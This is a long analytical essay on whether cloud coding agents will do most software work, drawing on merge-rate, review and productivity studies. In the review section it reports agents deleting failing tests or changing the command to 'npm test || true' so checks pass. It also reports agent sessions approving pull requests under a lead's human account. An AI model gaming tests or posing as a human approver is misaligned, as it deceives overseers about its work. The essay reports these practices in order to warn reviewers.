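Other measurements are mostly higher. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates merge rates of 84.3% for Claude and 73.5% for Codex, after adjusting for when the pull requests appeared. Amplifying found rates of 91.1% for Claude Code and 84.7% for Codex at the start of December. For Cursor's cloud agents, it found 64.6% between late June and mid-August and 72.7% in the autumn. Personal projects probably raise Amplifying's rates.

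Because repositories differ so much, the fairest comparison is between agents and people working in the same one. In the study of infrastructure code, people merged 87.4% of silent agents' pull requests and about 79% of humans'. Within the same repository, however, the merge rate was 4 percentage points lower for silent agents than for humans, and 10.4 points lower for disclosed agents. Silent agents apparently did much of their work in repositories that merge almost everything, which raised their overall rate.

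*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two earlier studies with similar results, one of which compared Claude Code's pull requests with human ones from the same developers and projects. But a rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. Only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent, according to research summarized in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026). Developers also reject duplicates and abandon work they no longer want.

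### How much cloud agents do

Jellyfish comes closest to measuring what Truell forecast. Its August 2026 edition, which covers more than 1,300 companies and 99 million pull requests, found that agent accounts opened or made at least one commit in 48% of pull requests at top adopters. This figure leaves out most work by agents running on laptops, because they usually commit under the developer's name. It also counts pull requests that a developer wrote, even if a cloud agent only corrected a typo.

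The definition has changed more than once:

| Jellyfish edition | Share at top adopters | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 8% | An agent opened it or made a commit |
| April 2026 | 35% | An agent opened it |
| July 2026 | 48% | An agent opened it |
| August 2026 | 48% | An agent opened it or made a commit |

A wider definition should have raised the August figure, so growth may have stalled that month, or Jellyfish may have changed only its wording. The rise between February and April is also suspiciously fast. Jellyfish's *The AI Divide Is Growing*, with data to the end of February, gives 14.5% for the 90th percentile of companies. The April edition, which lists the same total of 37 million pull requests, gives 35%. Part of the increase may come from a change in how Jellyfish counts or in which companies it calls top adopters.

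At the median company, the share was only about 2% at the end of February. Platform Engineering (2026) reports 1% for January. It also quotes Nicholas Arcolano, Jellyfish's head of research, as saying that in late 2025 autonomous agents seemed much more common on Twitter than in his data.

We can roughly estimate the median for August by assuming that the median company's share grew as fast as the leaders' share. Because a share can't grow past 100%, we compare odds, the share divided by the remainder. The leaders' odds rose from 14.5/85.5, or 0.17, to 48/52, or 0.92, a factor of about 5.4. Multiplying the odds for the median company's 2% share by the same factor gives a share of about 10%. If the leaders' figures overstate their growth, the true number is lower.

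Amplifying's public data suggest something similar. It counted about 2.1 million agent pull requests in one week in late October. About 480,000, or 23%, came from Codex's cloud service, Cursor's cloud agents, Copilot's agent, Jules and Devin, all of which run in data centers. Claude Code produced the other 1.6 million, but the mark it leaves on pull requests doesn't show where it ran.

Amplifying's *Agent Trends* reports that Claude Code opened 207,000 pull requests on October 31, or 19.8% of the public total. That implies about 7.3 million public pull requests a week, so the services known to run in the cloud opened about 7% of them. Cloud agents' true share is higher if some of Claude Code's work also ran in the cloud, but even all the marked pull requests would make up less than a third of the total.

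GitHub named cloud execution, better models and better tools as reasons for the surge in agents' work that began around June. It didn't estimate how much each contributed.

### Testing the forecast

Truell's forecast runs until late February 2027. He didn't specify whose development work he meant, how to measure it, or what percentage would count as a "vast majority", so whether he is right depends heavily on how we interpret the forecast.

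The forecast is easiest to meet if it covers only Cursor's own merged pull requests. Cloud agents' share of these was 35% in late February 2026. Daily News put it at 56% on July 30, though Cursor said only "more than half". If the 56% figure is right, the share rose 21 percentage points in 154 days. At that rate, it would reach about 85% a year after the February figure.

A straight line would eventually pass 100%, and the last tasks to go to agents are likely to be the ones they do worst. A logistic curve allows for this by multiplying the odds by a constant factor in each period:

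```
odds in February 2026      0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54
odds in July 2026          0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27
growth in 154 days         1.27 / 0.54 = 2.36
growth in 365 days         2.36^(365/154) = 7.7
odds in February 2027      0.54 × 7.7 = about 4.1
share in February 2027     4.1 / 5.1 = about 80%
```

Both results depend on which figures we use. For the last row of the table, I assume Cursor measured its December share mid-month.

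| Starting share | July share | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% in February | 56% | 85% | 81% |
| 35% in February | 51% | 73% | 72% |
| 10% in December | 56% | 99% | 92% |

The last row is probably too optimistic, since the rise in early 2026 owed a lot to giving agents their own computers, which Cursor could do only once. I'd guess the share will be between 70% and 85%. On the logistic curve from 35% to 56%, it passes 75% around the end of December 2026 but doesn't reach 90% until July 2027. The forecast would then be correct if "vast majority" means three quarters, but not if it means nine tenths.

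This version is also the least interesting, because Truell wrote about the future of software development, and readers outside Cursor had little reason to care how one startup's pull requests would be divided. Adoption among his customers, who have access to the same agents, is a fairer test of the forecast.

Cursor hasn't published a cloud-agent share for its customers, although it presumably has much of the data. Ordinary users seem to be far behind the leaders, judging by what it has published. They differ in their use of subagents, helpers to which an agent delegates part of a task, as well as in running agents in parallel. Cursor reports that 81% of its power users used subagents on June 29, compared with 15% of the median group. Public pull requests from Cursor's cloud agents were also fairly flat in the autumn, at about 119,000 a week in late October and 107,000 in late November.

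We can apply the logistic method to Jellyfish's data to estimate adoption across the profession. If the odds grew by another factor of 5.4 between August and February, cloud agents would account for about 83% of pull requests at the leading companies and 38% at the median one. That assumption is generous, because there are doubts about the earlier growth in Jellyfish's data and there was no growth between July and August. Even with it, the forecast would come true only for the leading companies.

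GitHub's figures lead to much the same conclusion. Extrapolating the rise from 17% in March to 40% in September gives about 64% of pull requests in February 2027. That is a clear majority, but it includes the work of synchronous agents.

Measuring lines of code instead of pull requests could raise or lower these numbers. At Cursor, an 80% share of pull requests would mean 67% of the lines if the agents' changes were half as long as the others, and 89% if they were twice as long. For the median company, the only relevant number is Jellyfish's 28%, which covers every kind of AI assistance and changed little between April and July.

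Hours are harder to interpret. If an agent's running time counts as work, a developer who runs ten agents throughout an eight-hour day has already delegated 80 of 88 hours, or 91%. By that measure, the forecast had already come true for Cursor's heaviest users when Truell made it. A better measure, which none of these surveys or counts provides, would compare the time people would have needed to do the agents' work with the hours they still spend on planning, design, review and repairs.

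So the forecast has a good chance of coming true for Cursor's own pull requests and some chance at the companies that use cloud agents most. For the profession as a whole, it will almost certainly fail if "cloud agent" means an agent that works unattended in a data center. Truell would have a better case if the forecast also covered agents working unattended on laptops, though none of these counts can identify them. Where an agent runs is also becoming a weaker indication of whether it works unattended. Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe* that a Copilot cloud session can now move between an app, a code editor, the command line and the web, so a developer can let the agent start a task unattended and then direct the rest turn by turn.

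## Reviewing agents' work: output, quality and human checking

Truell expected developers to spend their time defining problems and judging results. That expectation holds only if people can, and do, check agents' work about as fast as it arrives.

### What a video leaves out

Nelle told Latent Space that reviewing code had become a bottleneck now that agents write so much more of it. He described giving one prompt to four models and getting back four diffs of about 700 lines each. Nobody wants to read 2,800 lines just to choose between them, but he will gladly watch four short videos and continue with the most promising version.

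A video is enough for that choice, since he only needs to know which version comes closest to what he asked for. Deciding whether to merge takes more than a video. For example, an agent tested the earlier error message for overlong passwords and keys with copies of the letter A. If its code also copied the rejected key into a log that everyone at the company can read, the video would look the same. It would also look the same if the code miscounted accented letters and rejected some valid passwords, because the agent tried only one letter. Nor would the video show whether the agent had typed the size limit into a second file instead of reusing the existing setting, which would cause no problem until somebody changed the limit in only one of the two places.

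Passing tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent can change the tests too. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that some agents get past a failing test by deleting it or by changing the command that runs it:

```
- npm test
+ npm test || true
```

The new command reports success whether or not the tests pass. A reviewer who reads the diff can spot this in seconds, but a video of the running program would never show it. GitHub advises reviewers to block any change that weakens the tests until somebody justifies it.

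### Bugbot and other automated reviewers

Cursor also has an automated reviewer, Bugbot, which comments on likely bugs in pull requests. At about the time of Truell's essay, Cursor added Autofix, which lets Bugbot repair the bugs it finds. Nelle said this worked well in many cases. For others, he had written a command that passes Bugbot's comments back to the agent that made the change. That agent still has the original request, which can help it infer what the developer wanted.

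The same lack of context limits what an automated reviewer can find. It can detect that a function crashes on an empty list, but if the developer wanted a toggle switch and got a working checkbox, the diff alone doesn't reveal the mistake. It may also miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both run on similar models. If a person and a program each catch 60% of bugs, together they catch 84% if their misses are unrelated (1 - 0.4 × 0.4), but still only 60% if they always miss the same bugs.

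Automated review can still save human attention for the changes that need it. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes how the company, which sells customer support software, built a review program that approves low-risk pull requests by itself. The number of merged pull requests rose to 2.4 times its level before agents. For large pull requests, which the program generally left to people, the number rose to 3.5 times its earlier level, presumably because engineers had more time for them once they no longer had to approve the small ones. But these counts would also rise if the program approved bad changes.

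Results for GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer are harder to interpret. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that bots' pull requests were 21.5% less likely to merge at any given time if Copilot had reviewed them. It may have caught real problems, or it may have held up good changes with unhelpful comments.

### What developers accept in the editor

Cursor's Developer Habits Report for spring 2026 shows that the share of AI changes developers accepted without a separate manual step rose from 7% to about 36%. This is often read as evidence that people have stopped checking. The Pragmatic Engineer, which rounds the figures to 10% and 40%, describes the 40% as developers "who no longer personally check the code". It notes that the rise took only a month and coincided with the release of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

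That confuses approving each edit as the agent makes it with reviewing the finished diff. A developer working with an agent in her editor can approve each edit before it enters her files, or let the edits go straight in. If she lets them in, she can still read the whole diff before she opens a pull request, and a colleague can read it again before merging. Reading once at the end may even be better, since the agent often rewrites its early edits. The 36% measures how many changes skipped the edit-by-edit approval, and some unknown part of them skipped the later reviews too.

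Checking has also become more work. The 75th percentile of lines added per request rose from 126 to 345, so a quarter of requests now add at least 345 lines. Someone who reads 300 lines an hour would need about 25 minutes to read 126 lines and 69 minutes to read 345.

Cursor's evidence on quality is that the share of AI-written lines still in place after 60 minutes rose from about 76% to 81%. Better models probably explain part of this, but less checking would also raise the figure, because developers can't delete bad lines they haven't read. An hour is also a very short test, since the pull request may still be waiting for review and no customer has used the code. Developers may even be removing more lines than before. If the higher rate applies to the larger requests, a developer used to remove about 30 of 126 lines within the hour and now removes about 66 of 345.

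Many developers seem to skip checks even though they don't fully trust the code. In a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96% said they didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it.

### How much work merges without human review

Estimates of how often agents' work merges without human review vary widely. Jellyfish reports that AI tools were the only reviewers of 0.7% of merged pull requests at the median company, and of 3.5% or more at the companies that do this most. Amplifying's *Autonomy* found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests in May and early June 2026, and for 54.5% of a sample of 268 in July and August.

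Jellyfish divides by all merged pull requests, including those that people wrote, while Amplifying looks only at agents' pull requests. Jellyfish's definition also requires some review activity by an AI tool, so it appears to exclude pull requests that got no review. Suppose a company merges 1,000 pull requests, 100 of them from agents. Of those 100, 7 are reviewed only by an AI tool and 40 get no review. People review the rest of the 1,000. Jellyfish would report 0.7% (7 of 1,000) and Amplifying would report 47% (47 of 100).

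The two also study different kinds of projects. Jellyfish's customers are companies, many of which require a colleague's approval before merging. Amplifying samples public repositories that belong to an organization or have at least 10 stars, and some of these have a single maintainer and no one else to review the code. Amplifying counts only reviewers other than the pull request's author, so when an agent opens a pull request under its owner's name, Amplifying records no human review even if the owner reads every line before merging.

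Cursor's agents do better than most on this measure, but their rate has fallen in Amplifying's samples:

| Merged in 2026 between | Human review, organizations' or starred repositories | Human review, all sampled repositories |
|---|---|---|
| May 7 and June 5 | 87.5% | 60% |
| July 16 and August 14 | 70.7% | 40% |
| July 30 and August 28 | 77.8% | 35.8% |

Each row covers only 120 pull requests, and the middle column only some of those, so changes in that column could easily be chance. The drop from 60% to about 36% in the last column is too large to be chance. Users may have become less careful, or more hobbyists may have started using cloud agents.

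Amplifying also reports that only 7% of Cursor's merged pull requests had any review record on GitHub, even from a bot. This is compatible with the 35.8% because the two figures weight repositories differently. The earlier samples took 120 pull requests from 120 repositories, so each repository counted once. The 7% covers pull requests in general, so busy repositories count for more. For example, if one repository merges 900 unreviewed pull requests and nine others merge ten reviewed ones each, 90% of the repositories practice review but only 9% of the pull requests are reviewed.

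Human review was patchy before agents too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars. But in repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's had no review. We calculate from the paper's data that at least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also found a small gap, with 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's merged without human review in the average project.

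The content of people's comments in these reviews differed more. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues call these instructions steering. Steering fits Truell's picture of developers who give feedback instead of editing code, but someone can tell an agent to fix a failed check without evaluating the rest of the change. Even the remaining comments, which Duma and colleagues classed as human review, included one-word replies such as "thanks".

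*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of back and forth with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

### Does the code hold up after merging?

If reviewers approve agents' code too readily, more of it should need repair later. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line added to 182 public repositories over about a year. People and agents changed or removed agents' lines at a similar overall rate to human-written lines, but agents' lines received 46% more corrective maintenance (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, which undo a change). Agents' contributions also introduced more security weaknesses.

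Projects differed widely, and of the characteristics Xia and Miller examined, review was most strongly related to the extra maintenance. Each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code. A project that merges half of its pull requests unreviewed would therefore have about 26% more maintenance than one that merges a tenth unreviewed (1.06^4 = 1.26). The relationship may not be causal, since a team that skips reviews may also write vague instructions and few tests. Still, it is what we'd expect if human reviewers catch problems that agents miss.

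Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated several studies' designs on 854,139 lines of code from 215 repositories. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant difference within repositories in how soon agents' and people's lines changed. But whether agents' code needed more corrective work depended on how they classified changes as repairs. Simple keyword rules agreed with human judgments much less often than language models did.

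Rahman and colleagues also compared lines of code written by agents and people in 88 ways. Code from supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. In comparisons across repositories, code from Devin, the most autonomous agent in the data, appeared to change sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when they treated every line as independent. But lines in one repository aren't independent, because a single cleanup can change thousands of them. When they allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than after shuffling the labels.

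Over months, as over the 60 minutes in Cursor's figure, a line of code may last because it is correct or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. Reverts are a clearer sign of trouble. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found no statistically detectable difference between the revert rates of Cursor's pull requests and people's. Codex's rate was about half the human rate, and Devin's was about 1.3 times the human rate.

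These results show that merging is a poor test of quality, but they don't support the idea that agents' code generally fails after it merges. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) drew that conclusion about merging from 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, many of which added new problems. Differences between agents mostly disappeared after adjusting for the size of their changes, so larger pull requests bring more problems whichever agent writes them.

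### Does more code mean more finished software?

People debating Truell's thesis often cite three well-known studies of AI and productivity. All three mainly concern tools that a developer directs as she works, so they offer only indirect evidence about the thesis.

The most favorable study is by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, who found, as noted earlier, that Cursor users merged 39% more pull requests. Sarkar compared companies before and after Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code, using companies without the agent as a baseline. The blog post *University of Chicago Study Reveals AI Agents Boost Developer Output by 39%* adds that reverts and later bug fixes did not rise substantially. If so, companies didn't get the extra merges simply by approving worse code, at least in the short term.

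Sarkar's study also offers some evidence about Truell's idea of the developer's new job. According to Plushcap's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, developers accepted 6% more of the agent's code for each additional standard deviation of experience. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* reports that experienced developers were more likely to plan before asking for code, and that people who planned first accepted more of it. Defining the problem well seems to help, but the people who were best at it had learned by writing and reading code for years. It isn't clear how someone who starts her career supervising agents would develop the same judgment.

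Results from open-source projects are less favorable. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 repositories that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that hadn't. It used difference-in-differences, which measures how much more the adopters changed than the comparison group. For example, if code complexity rises from 100 to 156 among adopters and from 100 to 110 in similar projects, the estimated effect of Cursor is a rise of about 42% (156 / 110 = 1.42).

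They found that complexity, a measure of how hard code is for a person to follow, rose by the same amount. Warnings from a program that looks for likely mistakes rose by 30%. Both increases persisted, but the projects were significantly faster for only two months, with commits up 55% in the first and 14.5% in the second.

Bad code alone probably didn't cancel out the gain. The model used by He and colleagues suggests that this would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity. They think many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Much of the increase in warnings came from having more code. After they controlled for the growth of the code, Cursor was still associated with about 9% more complexity, but with no significant increase in warnings.

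Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and its agent became the default only in February 2025. The median project had three contributors. The study is therefore weak evidence of how a large company with strict reviews would fare with the cloud agents of late 2026. It does show that output can jump in the first month and then fall, which is a reason for caution about any company's early results.

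In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 real tasks. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI tools, and the developers usually chose Cursor when AI was allowed. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. That error is a good reason not to rely on developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

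By February 2026 the result was out of date, and METR had trouble replacing it. METR (2026) reports a larger experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they kept some tasks out of the experiment because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

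Parallel agents also made working time harder to measure. If a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for two hours, and then spends twenty minutes checking the result, the task takes two and a half hours by the clock but only half an hour of her time. Participants told METR that they found it hard to report their time on such tasks. An experiment that times one task after another can't easily measure the main benefit that Truell claims for cloud agents.

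The study closest to Truell's thesis is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). It used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and divided AI tools almost exactly as he does. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding synchronous agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous ones brought it to 180%.

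Finished software increased much less. The same developers worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and synchronous agents by 20%, which compound to 32% (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32). Autonomous agents thus seem to have added nothing to releases, although they had been available for only a short time. The number of new apps also rose in several app stores, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

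Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work of reviewing and releasing it. A simplified version with one human stage and equal weights shows how strong this limit is:

```
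output = (0.5 × code^(-3) + 0.5 × review^(-3))^(-1/3)
```

The exponent of -3 comes from the elasticity (1 - 1/0.25 = -3). If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling code alone raises it by only 21%. Ten times as much code with the same amount of review raises output by 26%, and adding even more code raises it almost no further.

On this account, cloud agents will increase output substantially only if review gets faster too, through better agents, better automated reviewers or changes that are easier to check. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* quotes Truell acknowledging that for most teams "reviewing code looks the same as it did three years ago", and notes that Cursor then bought Graphite, a startup that makes code review tools.

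### Who answers for a change nobody read

Skipping review saves time at first but makes software riskier to extend. In the warning about vibe coding that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, Truell compared it to putting up four walls and a roof without knowing what is under the floorboards or how the wiring works. The house may stand at first, but each new floor adds weight to a foundation that nobody has inspected. Agents that work unattended add code faster, so a mistake that a developer might once have found the next week can have a month's worth of code built on it by the time somebody looks.

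When an agent's change causes damage, it can be hard to determine who was supposed to check it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out that the developer who prompts an agent has two possible roles. She is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but if the agent is a tool, she is the author and has approved her own work. Treating the agent as a tool makes more sense for assigning responsibility, since a company can't discipline an agent or make it pay for a customer's losses. On that view, a pull request that only she has read still needs another reviewer.

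Requiring a second person's approval doesn't guarantee that a second person reviewed the work. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined a financial technology startup that had started requiring approval from someone other than the author. Of 360 such approvals, 101 came from the lead developer's account, and agent sessions had submitted 88 of those, on pull requests by the company's other engineers. GitHub attributes each one to a human account, so an auditor who counted approvals would find nothing wrong.

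Human approvals were also less informative than they looked. On October 16, one engineer approved two pull requests that agents had built, on the written condition that someone first fix a figure that could be wrong without anyone noticing. The platform has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary ones, and both changes were merged through the lead's account without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request with the fix for one of them.

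## Whether three eras is the right division

Truell could be right about how much work cloud agents will do and still be wrong to call their rise an era. Calling it an era implies that AI-assisted programming changes in distinct stages and that cloud agents begin a new one. A stage might begin when a tool does something no earlier tool could, when most developers use it, or when it replaces the previous method. These can happen years apart, so the number of eras and their dates depend on which one is used to mark the start.

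### Three tests for an era

Tab and synchronous agents each brought a new capability. Tab could suggest an edit the programmer hadn't started, and synchronous agents could run the code and respond to the result. Cloud agents are a less clear case, since agents on laptops can also work unattended for hours. Running agents in the cloud makes room for many of them and, since February 2026, gives each one a fully equipped desktop. Nelle told Latent Space that this had been "a really big step change in capability" inside Cursor.

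If an era is defined by the tool most users choose, Truell's figures put Cursor's customers in the Tab era in March 2025 and in an agent era by February 2026. If the ratio of agent users to Tab users had grown at a constant monthly rate from 0.4 to 2, it would have reached 1 in mid-September. Truell said the change was slow over the summer and then fast, so the real date was probably later. Agents had led for perhaps five months when he announced the third era. Cloud agents still don't meet this standard outside the leading companies, since they probably handle only about a tenth of pull requests at the median company.

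It is fairer to divide the eras by which method a developer tries first on an ordinary task than by whether each tool has fully displaced the one before it. No tool has met that stricter test. Cursor 3.13 even added a counter for lines from Tab beside one for agents, as a user noticed in the forum thread *What do Agent AI Stats (Today) and Tab AI Stats actually measure?* Osmani compares the move to agents with the move from assembly language, which spells out a processor's individual instructions, to C, which a compiler translates into them. Some programmers still write assembly, but nobody concludes that C failed to replace it.

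| | New capability | Most developers use it | First choice for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tab | Yes | At Cursor's customers in March 2025 | For small edits |
| Synchronous agents | Yes | Probably | For many developers |
| Cloud agents | Partly | No | At Cursor and some other companies |

Truell's essay uses different tests for its two boundaries. He ends the Tab era when agent users outnumber Tab users, but he begins the cloud era with a new capability and one company's pull requests. The third era would not have started if he had required a majority of users both times, and the second would have started in early 2025, while Tab users still outnumbered agent users, if he had required only a new capability.

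### Other ways to divide the same history

Truell himself doesn't always count three eras. In Anthropic's *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*, he lists four: Tab, the assistive editor, coding agents and remote agents. He doesn't define the assistive editor, but it presumably covers tools that rewrite a selected passage or answer questions beside the code, including the chatbot, which the essay left out.

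He also describes customers whose agents fix issues, upgrade third-party software and patch security flaws without waiting for a developer to ask. Neither of his lists separates these agents from ones that a person starts. That difference may matter more to a developer than whether the agent runs on her laptop or in a data center.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded to Cursor's chart on February 27. Blockchain.News' *Cursor Usage Shift* (2026) reports that he described a sequence from no AI to Tab, one agent, parallel agents and perhaps teams of agents. He said the best setup moves along this sequence as models improve, and that developers give up useful help if they move too late and create chaos if they move too early. He advised spending about 80% of the time on a setup that works and 20% on trying the next one.

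Truell's history leaves out the time developers can lose by moving early. A developer who spends a fifth of her time on experiments that produce nothing she can use loses a fifth of her output. To make up for it, she needs a setup that makes the other four fifths of her time 25% more productive (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Karpathy has lost time this way himself. According to gu-log's summary, he ran eight agents as a research team one weekend and found them excellent at carrying out experiments but terrible at designing them.

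Karpathy's steps also depend on how many agents a developer runs, while Truell's eras depend on where the agents run. A developer with four agents on her laptop has reached Karpathy's parallel step but is still in Truell's second era, and a colleague with one cloud agent is in the third era without having reached the parallel step. Karpathy's version is better advice for an individual, but it doesn't cover how closely anyone should check the agents' work.

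The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro's scheme does. It borrows from the levels that US regulators use for self-driving cars, and its names mostly describe the role that the AI plays. Willison (2026), in *The Five Levels*, points out that there are really six, because they start at zero. The last column below is a rough match to the tools in this history:

| Level | What the developer does | Closest tool |
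|---|---|---|
| 0. Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code and accepts or pastes in snippets | Tab or a chatbot |
| 1. Coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews them fully | Chatbot or synchronous agent |
| 2. Junior developer | Works alongside the model and reviews every line | Synchronous agent |
| 3. Developer | Reviews code full time, most of it from AI | Synchronous or cloud agent |
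| 4. Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans while agents do the rest | Cloud agents |
| 5. Dark software factory | Supplies only intent and instructions | No tool in Truell's three eras |

Shapiro's levels measure how much attention a person gives the agents' work, which Truell's eras measure only indirectly. A developer who reads every diff from ten cloud agents is at level 3. If she starts approving changes after watching only the agents' videos, she moves toward level 4 without changing tools. Cursor uses a similar scale, described in ZenML's *Building a Software Factory with AI Agents at Scale*, a summary of a Cursor talk. That scale also ends with a dark factory, in which agents build, test and ship the software.

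Assigning each developer a single level is still too simple. Phoenix, in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, argues that the level is "a property of the repository, not the developer and not the model". The same person might let an agent work alone on a website with thorough tests, then read every line it writes for an old billing system with none. Phoenix goes too far in excluding the model, since a better one makes fewer mistakes for the tests to catch. The developer matters too. *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* quotes an analysis by Anthropic in which new users of Claude Code let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. Within the same tool, they had moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looked wrong.

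Karpathy had already offered a much broader division in June 2025. As *What's Software 3.0?* (2025) summarizes it, people first wrote code, then trained neural networks, and now prompt language models in plain language. This division classifies software by what it is made of. If a developer asks an agent in English to add a table export, the agent still writes ordinary code, so the program belongs to Karpathy's first kind even though the developer worked in the third way. His scheme helps explain why people who can't program can now make software, but it doesn't separate synchronous agents from cloud agents, because both take instructions in English.

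Cursor later made Truell's eras more like Shapiro's levels. Its sales page, *The AI software factory*, calls them a "maturity curve" and claims that every team moves from Tab to synchronous agents to cloud agents. This claim is stronger than the essay's, because an era can describe a profession even if many teams skip it. A startup founded in late 2026, for example, may use cloud agents from its first day. Cursor's page gives no evidence that teams follow its curve, whereas Shapiro has seen dozens of companies move through his levels, according to a passage quoted in a blog post also called *The Five Levels*.

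### The factory image

Truell compared the developer's new job to building a factory. Osmani develops the comparison in an essay responding to Truell. Each agent gets a task, a set of tools, background documents and a way to check whether its work succeeded. The developer designs this system and improves it when the results are poor.

The image is most useful for explaining why specifications matter more as the number of agents grows. Suppose a developer asks five agents to let customers see their past orders on the website, in the app, by email, in a file and in a printed report. She doesn't mention canceled orders. Two agents include them, two leave them out, and one includes them and also counts them in the total spent. One programmer would probably have noticed the question and answered it once. Osmani warns that each parallel run gets a vague requirement wrong in a slightly different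 way.

Testing, the factory's form of inspection, needs the same care. Osmani recommends writing tests before the code, because a test written afterward may only confirm what the code does. Suppose shipping should cost $8 for parcels up to 5 kg, but an agent's code charges nothing at exactly 5 kg. If the agent then writes a test by running the code and recording the result, the test will expect $0 and will fail when somebody fixes the bug.

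The comparison is misleading about what the factory produces. A car factory makes the same design thousands of times, but software doesn't need a factory for that because copying a finished program costs almost nothing. Programmers' work is more like that of the car company's design department than its assembly line, since it comes before production and each task differs from the last.

Checking a random sample can show that something is wrong with agents' work, but it can't replace reading the changes that matter. In a factory, if a machine drifts out of adjustment and spoils a fifth of its parts, an inspector who checks 20 at random has about a 99% chance of finding a bad one (1 - 0.8^20). She can then fix the machine and scrap the batch. But if agents open 100 pull requests and 20 contain unrelated bugs, a reviewer who checks 20 at random will find about four of the bugs, and fixing those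 leaves the other 16 in place.

The factory image fits repetitive maintenance best. Cursor says on its sales page that most engineering time goes to work such as migrations, upgrades and flaky tests, and that agents suit this work because it is steady and well defined. Moving hundreds of files to a new styling system does resemble factory production, and a mistake in the instructions will show up in many files at once. ZenML lists consistency among Cursor's reasons for wanting a factory, and consistency helps most in this kind of work.

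Osmani's other comparison is better for one-off tasks. He likens an agent to a new engineer who explores the code, searches its history and asks colleagues when stuck. He suggests checking whether a new engineer could use only the documentation and history to work out why the code is organized as it is. If not, an agent will struggle too.

### Self-driving codebases

People still inspect and accept the work in Osmani's factory. Cursor has a more ambitious goal. In their April announcement, Truell and Asif promised to keep investing in the editor "until codebases are self-driving", meaning that agents would also merge their changes, release them to users and deal with problems afterward.

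Cursor hasn't reached this point. In *Building your own software factory*, Zakariasson (2026), one of its engineers, says that only parts of the product and the organization run fairly autonomously. Nelle described a joke at Cursor in which somebody mentions a feature and a colleague replies that he already has a pull request for it. Turning that pull request into a change people were confident enough to merge was still hard. Nelle expected ten-person startups to need safeguards that only companies with thousands of people used to need, such as staged releases and automatic detection of new faults.

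Staged releases limit the damage from a mistake nobody caught. If a bug affects one user in ten and a company has a million users, releasing it to everyone harms 100,000 people. Releasing it first to 1% of users harms about 1,000, provided that monitoring detects the bug before the next stage. A company can therefore accept some changes without reading them, but only where it can detect failures quickly and tolerate a few.

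A game developer quoted by Willison has come close to a self-driving codebase. Its agents release changes so often that the team treats an hour without a release as its most severe kind of incident. The team can undo a broken change in 30 seconds. An alert starts an agent that takes charge of the problem, and the developers break things on purpose to check that this works. Willison thought this was going surprisingly well for a game but had trouble imagining it for software with higher stakes. Undoing a change restores the old code but doesn't reverse what the broken code did in the meantime. Players can restart a level, but a bank whose software sent thousands of payments twice would still have to recover the money.

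None of the three eras describes this arrangement. If it spreads, it would probably deserve to be called a new era more than the move from a laptop to a data center does, because nobody would need to approve each change.

### Cursor 3 and the people who still want to code

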